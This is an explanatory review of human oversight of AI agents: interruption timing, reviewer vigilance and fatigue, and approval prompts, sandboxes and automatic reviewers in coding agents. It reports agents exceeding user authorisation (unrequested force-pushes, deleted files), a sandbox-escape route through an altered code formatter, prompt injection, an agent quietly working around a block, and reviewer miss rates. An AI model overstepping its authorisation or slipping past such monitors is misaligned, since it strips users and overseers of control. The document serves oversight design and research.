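A user may not reach a breakpoint for an hour, and some messages can't wait that long. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005), in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, studied a policy called bounded deferral. If the user is busy when a message arrives, the system holds it until the user is free or a set time has passed.

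The policy works well if busy spells are short, as they were at Microsoft. Horvitz and colleagues logged the activity of 113 employees, who each defined which programs and conversations counted as busy. The 4,803 busy spells logged over three days averaged 43 seconds, and the great majority ended within two minutes. The researchers then calculated from a week of two people's email that holding alerts for up to four minutes would have cut those arriving during busy spells from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to none for the other. The calculation was based on logs, so it doesn't show whether either person would have noticed or liked the difference.

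Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, work out how long the limit should be. Let *c* be the cost of interrupting a busy user, *λ* the rate at which busy users become free, and *f*(*t*) the total cost of delaying the message by time *t*. In the simplest case, where the chance of becoming free in the next moment doesn't depend on how long the user has been busy, it pays to keep waiting while

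*f*′(*t*) < *λc*.

The left-hand side is the harm from waiting another moment, and the right-hand side is the expected benefit of waiting, which is the probability that the user becomes free in that moment multiplied by the disruption this would avoid.

Suppose an agent has a question for a busy user, who will be free in one minute on average (*λ* = 1). Interrupting now would take 3 minutes of the user's attention, so waiting is worthwhile as long as each minute of delay is less bad than losing 3 minutes of attention. For the first two minutes the agent has other work, and each minute of delay is as bad as losing 0.5 minutes of attention. After that a customer is waiting, and each minute of delay is as bad as losing 5.

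| Longest wait | Chance of interrupting a busy user | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3.00 |
| 1 minute | 37% | 1.42 |
| 2 minutes | 14% | 0.84 |
| 4 minutes | 2% | 1.07 |
| No limit | 0% | 1.11 |

The best limit on the wait is two minutes, after which the delay does more harm than the interruption it might avoid. Even a shorter wait provides most of the benefit.

If the user is in a long meeting, with an average of ten minutes until they are free, *λc* falls to 0.3. This is below even the early cost of delay, so the agent should instead interrupt at once. A policy of always waiting for busy people would wrongly hold the message back. If a message soon goes stale, so that further delay stops mattering, it may be best never to interrupt and to let the user find it when they are free.

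Turning alerts off altogether is a cruder solution with mixed effects. When Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) asked people to switch off their email notifications for a week, some checked their email less often and others more often. Someone who worries about missing an agent's question may keep checking for one, and each check interrupts their work.

### Too little warning

Deferring a question relies on the person being able to answer as soon as they see it. When a machine hands over control of something already moving, the person needs time to understand the situation, and a request that comes too late is almost as bad as no request at all.

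Automated driving provides the clearest measurements. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) had 26 people in a driving simulator take back control from an automated car at its request, in non-emergency conditions. The drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds, and they were slower and more variable when they had been reading a magazine than when they had been monitoring the car. At 110 km/h, a car covers roughly 60 metres in 2 seconds and 800 metres in 26. Eriksson and Stanton argue that designers should allow for this variation, since a warning timed for the average driver leaves many people without enough time.

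A short takeover time also doesn't show that the driver took over well. It measures only how quickly the driver takes control, and a startled driver can grab the wheel in two seconds without knowing whether there is a lorry in the next lane. Drivers given less time will probably respond faster, but they will have looked at less first. To find out whether the warning was long enough, researchers therefore have to measure what the driver did next, such as whether they checked the mirrors or drifted out of the lane.

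People who have fallen out of the loop start with a poor understanding of what the system is doing. The National Academies point out that making the system more transparent helps only once people are looking at it. The Academies also list ways to rebuild a person's understanding quickly as a research need, which suggests that no dependable method existed in 2022.

An agent's user can be in the same position. Grigorev read the command that deleted his course platform without knowing that the state file had changed, and he would not have learned this by looking at the command for longer. Unlike a car, a software agent can usually stop and wait safely. An agent that needs a decision before a deadline should ask early enough for a slow reader to answer, and should say what has changed since the person last looked.

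### Early and late answers for AI agents

The timing of an agent's question also affects its work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that works on a quarterly report for 30 actions before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters.

They measured this by controlling when the answer arrived. They took 84 tasks from *LHAW* (2026), a collection of long tasks whose instructions lack some important detail, and stopped the agents from asking. Instead, a message such as "the target format is CSV, not JSON" supplied the missing detail after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model needed with full instructions. The missing detail could be the goal (what to deliver), an input (which data to use), a constraint (a rule to follow) or context.

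These are the shares of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tests code repair.

| Missing detail | Full instructions | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
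| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

On MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal 10% of the way through a task helped nearly as much as full instructions, but by 30% it had lost most of its value. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark is the first or second action, and the agent in effect had to know the goal before it started. Answers about inputs lost their value more gradually.

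Gulati and colleagues explain the difference by commitment. If *C*(*t*) is the share of the actions so far that depend on the missing detail, then

value of the answer at time *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*(*t*)).

If 60% of the agent's work so far depends on an unclear detail, asking about it now has at most 40% of its original value. A misunderstood goal affects almost everything the agent does, while a missing data source affects only the steps that use the data.

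The bound assumes that the agent can't undo its work, but code is fairly easy to change. That may be why late answers worked much better on SWE-Bench Pro, where learning the goal at the 90% mark still raised success from 46% to 71%. These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. The evidence for the narrow window for goals comes only from MCP-Atlas, with 18 combinations of task and model. A third benchmark, of office work, was so hard that timing made little visible difference to success. But the share of early actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken still rose from zero to 22% as the answer came later.

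Agents asked late when the timing was left to them. In 300 sessions on the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may well behave differently.

### Before, in batches or as they arise

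Questions asked before the work starts cause little trouble for the agent or the user. The agent has nothing to redo, and the user still remembers the details of the request and hasn't moved on to another task. This makes it the right time to settle the goal. Showing a plan first gives the user a chance to correct it, and users reject plans far more often than single actions. But the agent doesn't yet know what it will run into, and a long list of opening questions would include many that it could have answered by looking.

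Questions that come up later can go to the user one at a time or in a batch. Suppose an agent has a new question every ten minutes, five in all. Each takes a minute to answer, and the user needs three more minutes to recover lost context after each interruption. Asking the questions separately takes 20 minutes of the user's time, while asking them all when the last one comes up takes 8. Batching saves 12 minutes but delays the first four answers by 40, 30, 20 and 10 minutes, or 100 minutes in total. It is worthwhile only if delaying an answer by a minute does less harm than taking about seven seconds of the user's attention.

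That is plausible for a question about the wording of a button, which the agent can leave open while it does something else. It is much less plausible if the agent guesses and builds the next half hour of work on that guess. McFarlane's scheduled condition is the closest experimental evidence on batching, but we can infer little from it about this trade-off because participants played a game they could not pause and the interruptions were unrelated to it.

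A sensible agent would therefore use all three. It would confirm the goal before starting, hold minor questions until the user's next breakpoint or a time limit, whichever comes first, and interrupt at once before doing anything irreversible or if most of its remaining work depends on the answer.

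## How the flow of requests changes the reviewer

The cost threshold assumes that a reviewer's catch rate, the share of harmful actions they stop, is fixed. Most deferral rules assume the same about a person's accuracy, although Mou and colleagues and *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* let it change over a session. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, object that routing by the machine's estimate of risk assumes the reviewer has the same capacity for every case.

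The policy determines how many requests reach the reviewer, how many of them are needless, how rarely a harmful one appears and how dependable the machine seems. Each of these affects how well the reviewer performs.

### Long watches

During the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft hunting submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more signals as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In Mackworth's Clock Test, people watched a hand move round a blank dial in regular steps for two hours and reported its rare double jumps. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Across many later experiments, at least half of the total loss in accuracy came within the first 15 minutes.

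Researchers still disagree about what causes the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on it and weighs three explanations. People may become less able to tell a signal from the background, become less willing to report a doubtful one, or have stretches of time when they stop looking.

A permission prompt waits for an answer, unlike Mackworth's signals, which disappeared if nobody noticed them. Breast screening is more like answering prompts, and the decline doesn't appear there. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the work of 360 experts who read the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in England at their own pace. The experts' cancer detection rate stayed the same over 200 examinations without a real break. Their time per examination fell from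 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. The pattern held when two experts read the same batch in opposite orders, so easier cases at the end don't explain it.

A long session therefore does not necessarily impair the performance of a reviewer who is an expert, works at their own pace and knows that a miss could kill someone. A developer approving an agent's commands in the middle of other work probably meets fewer of these conditions.

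### Rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. In a simulated baggage check, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% of the images did.

Fleck and Mitroff objected that many of these misses are motor errors, which people make because they get used to pressing "no target". In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), most of the extra misses disappeared once people could correct their last answer. In later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, the effect remained even when people could make corrections.

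The effect also seems to occur in professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same images in a single session in which half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were caught by all six readers in the session. The readers also knew that the session was a test, but people would presumably take more care over real patients, which should have led them to miss fewer cancers in the clinic.

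Rare targets mostly make people less willing to report them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons, found that people who rarely saw a target demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. This shift was larger when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Its size is uncertain because smaller studies reported larger shifts.

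Reviewers can miss a rare kind of target even when targets in general are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who often stops an agent from overwriting a file may still approve a rare command that publishes a password.

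### False alarms and reliable machines

People also learn how often a warning is worth heeding. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton (1995) gave people a demanding task and an alarm system in which 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. Someone who does this with the 25% system ignores about three quarters of all alarms, including about three quarters of the true ones unless they can tell which are true.

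Many working alarm systems are no better than this. According to figures that Conklin and colleagues cite from the security company Vectra AI, security teams get an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot act on 67% of them and consider 83% false. In hospitals, between 85% and 99.4% of alarms are invalid. Most requests under a cautious routing policy are also false alarms, in the sense that the person would have changed nothing.

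A machine that rarely needs help creates the opposite difficulty, which researchers call complacency. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had people do a tracking task and manage a simulated aircraft's fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The system missed some faults, which people had to catch themselves. They caught about 33% of these when the system's reliability stayed constant and 82% when it alternated between higher and lower. When the gauges were their only task, people caught nearly all of them. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) reviewed such experiments and found that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

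The same system can cause both problems, depending on where the designer sets its threshold for asking. Lowering the threshold produces more needless requests, which teaches people to approve requests without scrutiny. If the threshold is raised, the system rarely asks, and people stop checking what it does on its own.

### A dangerous command for 1,053 testers

Anthropic published a test of approval prompts in August 2026, when it was about to replace most of them in Claude Code with an automatic reviewer, a model that allows or blocks each action. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not that it measured how they handled permission prompts. In each session, the text of one ordinary prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

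The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The reported overlaps give the full breakdown:

| | Automatic reviewer blocked it | Automatic reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column suggests that the testers would have added little as a second check. They stopped 6 of the 116 commands that got past the automatic reviewer, about 5%. If their successes had been unrelated to the automatic reviewer's, they would have stopped about 16. Together, the testers and the automatic reviewer would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the automatic reviewer alone.

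The number of earlier prompts also seemed to matter. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic reviewer's rate stayed the same. This fits the research on vigilance and false alarms but doesn't prove fatigue. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous command was randomized, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

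The study has other limits. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at stake, which probably made them less careful than a developer with a live database, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Each tester saw one planted command, so the results give a good average but almost no information about how much individuals differ. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and its account of the study gives no figure for harmless commands that the automatic reviewer would have blocked. That figure matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. The 75-point gap is too wide for the artificial setting to explain easily, but the 13.6% figure is much less reliable as an estimate for a professional guarding their own system.

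The 97% approval rate for permission prompts in ordinary use could come from attentive users, because most prompts are for harmless commands. In the earlier worked example, the threshold rule produced 100 requests a day, of which 3.8 on average were harmful, so a perfect reviewer would have approved 96% of them. Anthropic takes the 97% rate as a sign that many users are clicking by reflex, but distinguishing them from attentive users requires planting harmful commands among the requests.

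Users reject 39% of plans, so they clearly read some requests. A plan is about what the user wants, and it gives them more to disagree with than a command to list files does. Reviewing plans is therefore a better use of their attention, but the rejection rate doesn't show how well they catch dangerous plans, because nobody has measured how many they let through.

Other users no longer see some requests at all, so they catch none of the bad ones among them. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some time either switched off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

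### The threshold with an imperfect reviewer

If the reviewer catches a fraction *r* of harms, a request is worth making when the chance of harm *p* is above *c*/(*rH*). In the worked example, where a harm is a loss of *H* = 200 and a request is a loss of *c* = 2, the testers' results would change this threshold a lot.

| Catch rate | Threshold for asking |
|---|---|
| 100% (perfect reviewer) | 1% |
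| 17% (testers early in a session) | 5.9% |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 7.4% |
| 5% (testers after 50 prompts) | 20% |

Four policies for the example's 1,000 daily actions (900 with a 0.1% chance of harm, 90 with 2% and 10 with 20%) have these expected costs:

| Policy | Requests a day | Cost with a perfect reviewer | Cost with a catch rate of 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 940 | 940 |
| Ask only about the ten riskiest actions | 10 | 560 | 906 |
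| Ask above 1% | 100 | 380 | 1,037 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,812 |

Asking whenever the risk exceeds 1% is the best policy with a perfect reviewer, but with this one it is worse than never asking, because the 100 requests cost 200 and prevent only 103 of the 760 in expected harm. The best available policy is to ask about only the ten riskiest actions, which saves just 34 a day compared with never asking. A team in this position would gain far more from a better reviewer, or from a rollback that reduces the harm from mistakes, than from adjusting the threshold.

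The table still assumes that the catch rate is the same whether the reviewer gets ten requests or a thousand. Suppose instead that it is 17% for the first 50 requests of the day and 5% for the rest, a crude reading of the testers' results. If the agent asks only about the ten riskiest actions, the cost is 892. If it asks about 100 actions in no particular order, the average catch rate falls to 11% and the cost rises to 1,056. The 90 extra requests cost 180 to answer and prevent about 40 of harm, but harm from the ten riskiest actions rises by 24 because the reviewer is less likely to catch them.

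An extra request can therefore do damage by wearing out the attention that other requests need. If it lowers the average catch rate by *d*, and *S* is the total expected harm in the other actions under review, the rule becomes

ask when *rpH* > *c* + *dS*.

The last term weighs against each request, as a limit on the number of reviews would. Here the reviewer has time to answer every request, but more requests make the answers worse.

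The rarity of harmful actions strengthens the case for asking less often. On average, 0.47% of all 1,000 actions are harmful, compared with 3.8% of the 100 above the threshold and 20% of the ten riskiest. Under a selective policy, a larger share of the actions the reviewer sees are harmful, and people find targets better when they expect them. Nobody has tested this with approval prompts, but if it holds there too, the catch rate for the ten riskiest actions would be higher than the rate used in the table.

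### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

The effects so far last for a session or a shift. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that there is also lasting damage, and that "oversight degrades the overseer." Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Agents make mistakes that neither advance testing nor a check of the finished output will reliably catch, so somebody has to supervise them as they work.
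2. Supervision takes sustained attention, knowledge of the field and critical judgement.
3. People keep these abilities by using them, and agents take over the work in which people would use them.
4. Supervisors who seldom need to step in lose track of what the system is doing.
5. The better the agent becomes, the less prepared its supervisor is for the rare case that needs one.

Lisanne Bainbridge described this conclusion in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a possible feedback loop, though they do not show that it has happened. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents that write confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make careful review even harder.

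Experiments on complacency support the step about attention well, but the evidence on skill is newer and thinner. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI to spot growths during colonoscopy. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may explain the drop. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz straight afterwards, those who had used the assistant scored 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs, the skill needed to review an agent's code.

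Both studies are about people who let AI do part of their work. They support the third step but don't fully support the slogan, because supervision can also be practice. The English radiologists read every image in full and got no worse over a session. The effect of supervision probably depends on whether the reviewer still does the task in order to judge it, as a radiologist does, or only glances at a result, as many people do with a permission prompt.

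Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results to read, whereas an agent asks for authority to act, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The second is that better tools and explanations would help. They partly accept this, but point out that an explanation helps only if the user reads it critically, and that explanations can be wrong. The third is that well-aligned agents will not need supervision. They reply that nobody has shown this, and that training on human preferences can't ensure it if the people giving the preferences have stopped paying attention.

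The paper answers another objection less well. If supervision wears people out, one could ask less of them instead of giving them the support the paper recommends. The tester study favours asking less of them for single commands, where a machine caught six times as many dangerous ones. It provides less evidence about judging whether a plan is what the user wanted. Moving the easy catches to a machine would also leave people with the harmful actions it misses, which are rarer and perhaps harder to spot.

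### Planted tests, breaks and reasons

Airports in many countries already plant test cases. Their software projects a fake gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, tells the screener immediately if they have found one, and records the result. Screeners whose monthly results fall too low go back for training. The tests were meant for training and monitoring, but they may also make screeners better at finding real threats.

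In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls. One display in ten contained a T. For 50 of the students, the researchers mixed 50 test displays with a known T into 250 real ones. Another 52 students got their 50 test displays together halfway through, and half of those contained a T. Both groups found more of the real Ts than they did without tests, and false alarms did not increase. The benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common. When people had two different letters to look for, the tests mainly helped them find the one that appeared more often in the tests. Similarly, planted deletions would help a reviewer notice deletions but might do little to help them notice a leaked password.

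The students whose tests were mixed in saw many of them, enough to raise the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. Using fewer tests might still be worthwhile. In the worked example, five planted commands among 100 requests would cost 10 a day to answer, and they would break even if they raised the catch rate by 1.3 points. But other uses of the same effort might work as well or better. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not lead to more detections than having a second person read the images.

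Teams can also use planted cases to measure *r*, and this use doesn't depend on any of the above. Measuring a single reviewer takes many cases. With 50 tests and a catch rate near 50%, the estimate is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, so a team will usually learn more about its policy than about any one reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such records are a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to do well on the measure instead of the job.

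Breaks and rotation have been studied for longer, with mixed results. Klein and Feltmate report that in Mackworth's experiments a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, while urging people to concentrate had no effect. Field results are less encouraging. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study in which baggage screeners who worked for 20 minutes at a time detected no more simulated threats than screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose when to rest. In their own study, radiologists called back more women after a break but found no more cancers. The team recommends letting experts decide how long to work.

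For agents, the tester study suggests counting prompts as well as minutes. A colleague who takes over after 50 prompts starts fresh, but has to learn what the agent is doing before they can answer well. Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting the flow of requests instead. In their design for submarine crews, software estimates how busy the operator is from data the vessel already records, such as its depth and the number of nearby ships, and holds back low-value alerts when the load is high. It still occasionally sends the operator a case it could have handled alone, to keep them in practice. The design is untested, and Conklin and colleagues say its central assumption, that such data predict how well people review, may be false.

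Another proposal, from Mitchell and colleagues, is to make reviewers give reasons. At important moments, the system would ask what assumption an approval rests on, or what evidence would change the reviewer's mind. They report no trial of this with agents. In experiments on rare targets, forcing people to wait before answering did little to reduce misses, which suggests that slowing people down isn't enough by itself.

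Only some appeals to motivation reduce misses. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) asked untrained volunteers to look for cancers in mammograms, with 20 people in each condition. Signing a pledge to do their best made no difference, although it had helped other volunteers to find letters. Stressing the medical importance of the task did reduce misses. Falsely telling people that they were missing about 40% of the cancers also reduced misses, but those people raised more false alarms and were no better at telling cancers from normal tissue.

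Requiring a reason also adds to the burden of each request, so it matters which requests require one. Suppose it doubles the burden of a request from 2 to 4. For an action with a 20% chance of harm, each percentage point added to the catch rate prevents 0.4 of expected harm, so the requirement makes up for its added burden if it raises the catch rate by 5 points. For an action with a 2% chance of harm, it would have to raise the catch rate by 50 points.

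## Approval prompts and automatic reviewers for AI agents

An approval prompt asks a person for permission to carry out one action. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent in Claude Code's Manual mode can read files freely but stops for approval before most edits, shell commands and network connections. The user gets much the same prompt for renaming a test file as for deleting a database.

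Makers of coding agents have four main ways to cut the number of prompts, and most products combine several of them.

| Method | Friction | Risk it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of allowed and forbidden commands | A prompt for every unlisted command, and constant upkeep | Rules that are too broad, and harmful commands in a form the list doesn't cover |
| Sandbox | Requests to use the network or outside files, and work to set it up | Damage inside the boundary, and leaks through any permitted connection |
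| Rules based on reversibility and reach | Few prompts for local work, but one for every serious action, wanted or not | Commands whose text doesn't reveal their consequences |
| Automatic reviewer | Some false blocks, extra computing and a short delay | Dangerous actions that the reviewer misses |

### Lists of commands

An allow list names commands that run without a prompt, such as the one that runs a project's tests, and a deny list names commands that never run. Lists are predictable, and software enforces them. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, contrasts them with written instructions, which are only advisory. Lemkin's code freeze at Replit was such an instruction.

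An allow list can easily be too narrow or too broad. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes engineers at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, who kept editing their lists by hand and still saw Claude Code reject commands that they had joined together. Users tire of this and write broader rules. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and that rules allowing any Python or Node program were common. A Python program can delete a project or upload its passwords, so such a rule allows almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had the same Python rule. One settings file always allowed a command that starts a second agent with no checks.

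Deny lists have a different gap. They match a command as written, so they can miss the same deletion inside a script.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a command can reach, however the command is written. The agent works freely within those limits and asks for permission only when it needs to go beyond them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. A sandbox has to restrict both files and the network, because a hijacked agent could send out the user's private keys if the network were open, or escape the sandbox and gain network access if the files were.

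The standard Codex sandbox lets commands write in the project folder and read most of the computer, but gives them no network access, so the agent can't download a software package without asking. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* also describes a harm the sandbox allows. An agent could alter the project folder's copy of Prettier, a program that tidies code. Version control often ignores that part of the folder, so the change might not show up. The next time the user saved a file, their editor could run the altered program outside the sandbox.

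### Reversibility and reach

A designer who doesn't know how likely an action is to go wrong (*p* in the cost threshold) can still estimate how much harm it would do if it did (*H*). That harm depends mainly on whether anyone can undo the action and how far its effects reach beyond the task. Under Anthropic's current default rules for auto mode, an agent may delete the exact jobs it started earlier in the session, but not a database that it didn't create and the user didn't name. It may push code to the repository it is working in, but not force-push, which can overwrite other people's commits.

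The text of a command often doesn't show what it will affect. The Git command that discards uncommitted changes is harmless when there are none, so Claude Code checks for uncommitted work before running it. In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained several reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files (quoted in Willison, 2026). The variable HOME holds the location of the user's personal folder. Sottiaux said the model had tried to point HOME at a temporary folder and then deleted the personal folder by mistake, mostly when users had turned off both the sandbox and automatic review.

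Codex also relies on labels. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always needs approval to call an outside tool that is labeled destructive. This rule helps only if the tool's maker added the label.

### How auto mode works

Claude Code's automatic reviewer works in a setting called auto mode, which came out in March 2026 for Team plans, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* documents the first version in unusual detail. It sorts actions into three tiers:

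1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. Edits inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

Auto mode suspends broad allow rules, such as one that allows any Python program to run, because under those rules the commands most capable of doing damage would never reach the reviewer.

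The reviewer makes up to two checks. In the first, fast check, it outputs only "block" or "allow" and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the output is "allow", the action runs. Otherwise, the reviewer rechecks the same material, reasoning step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the fast check, so only a small share need the slower one.

The reviewer gets the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Leaving out the explanations keeps the agent from talking the reviewer into approving something. The results are left out because they might contain a prompt injection, which is text planted in a file or web page to hijack an AI system. A separate scan checks the results for prompt injections and warns the agent if it finds one.

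If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a job with a certain number, a reviewer that can't see the results of earlier commands can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. In Anthropic's tests, though, the reviewer caught fewer real oversteps when it also saw the agent's explanations and results. It missed the fewest when it saw only the commands, but then it blocked actions that the user had plainly requested.

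The reviewer also judges whether the user authorised the action. A request to clean up branches, which are parallel versions of the code, does not authorise deleting a batch of them from the shared server. To clear a block, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch being force-pushed. The user can also forbid an action in conversation, for example by writing "don't push", but a deny rule is more dependable. Anthropic warns that the reviewer rereads limits stated in conversation each time, so they can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation.

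When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent is told the reason and looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user again. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. If a script started the agent and nobody is available to ask, the action doesn't run and the agent continues without it.

### Error rates by stage

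Anthropic tested the first version on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised while trying to help, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders.

| | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 ordinary actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Oversteps missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
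| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check can only release actions that the fast check stopped, so it reduces false blocks at the price of more misses.

A miss rate of 17% in 52 cases means about nine misses. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample shows that the reviewer lets through a meaningful share of real oversteps, but it is too small to show whether the reviewer catches deletions more reliably than leaked passwords.

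Two problems with how Anthropic collected and used the cases suggest that the true miss rate is higher than 17%. First, the set includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later. An overstep that looked reasonable to everyone would be missing, and it might well look reasonable to the reviewer too. Second, Anthropic also used these cases to tune the fast check and to decide what the reviewer should see, which tends to make the results look better than they would on new cases.

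In most of the misses in Anthropic's small set, the reviewer recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. In one case, a user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer treated this as consent to a force-push, which the user had not mentioned. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found that auto mode missed a much larger share of dangerous actions when requests were deliberately ambiguous.

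Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public, after the safety company Apollo Research tested it with artificial attacks. The reviewer's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would normally do unprompted, so neither figure estimates the reviewer's miss rate in everyday work.

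### Ten dangerous actions in ten thousand

Suppose that 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. Applying the March error rates gives these results:

| | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 849 | 40 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1% | 17% |

With both checks, the reviewer makes about 8 correct blocks and 40 false ones. It correctly allows 99.6% of harmless actions, but five out of six blocks are mistakes because there are 999 harmless actions for every dangerous one. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, the same reviewer would make 83 correct blocks and 40 false ones. The share of correct blocks in a company's logs is a poor measure of the reviewer because it depends heavily on how often the agent attempts dangerous actions.

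In auto mode, the agent usually has to retry only once after a false block, so forty false blocks are less of a nuisance than if each one stopped the work until a person came back. An agent that can't upload a file to one place may save it somewhere else and carry on, and the user may never notice.

Other products send doubtful cases to the user. In GitHub Copilot, a model approves requests that are clearly safe and refers all others to a person (GitHub, 2026). With the error rates above, a person would get 48 requests instead of 10,000, and one in six would be dangerous instead of one in a thousand. People might also catch a larger share of the dangerous ones, since they find targets better when targets are less rare. However, the agent would have to wait for a person's decision 48 times.

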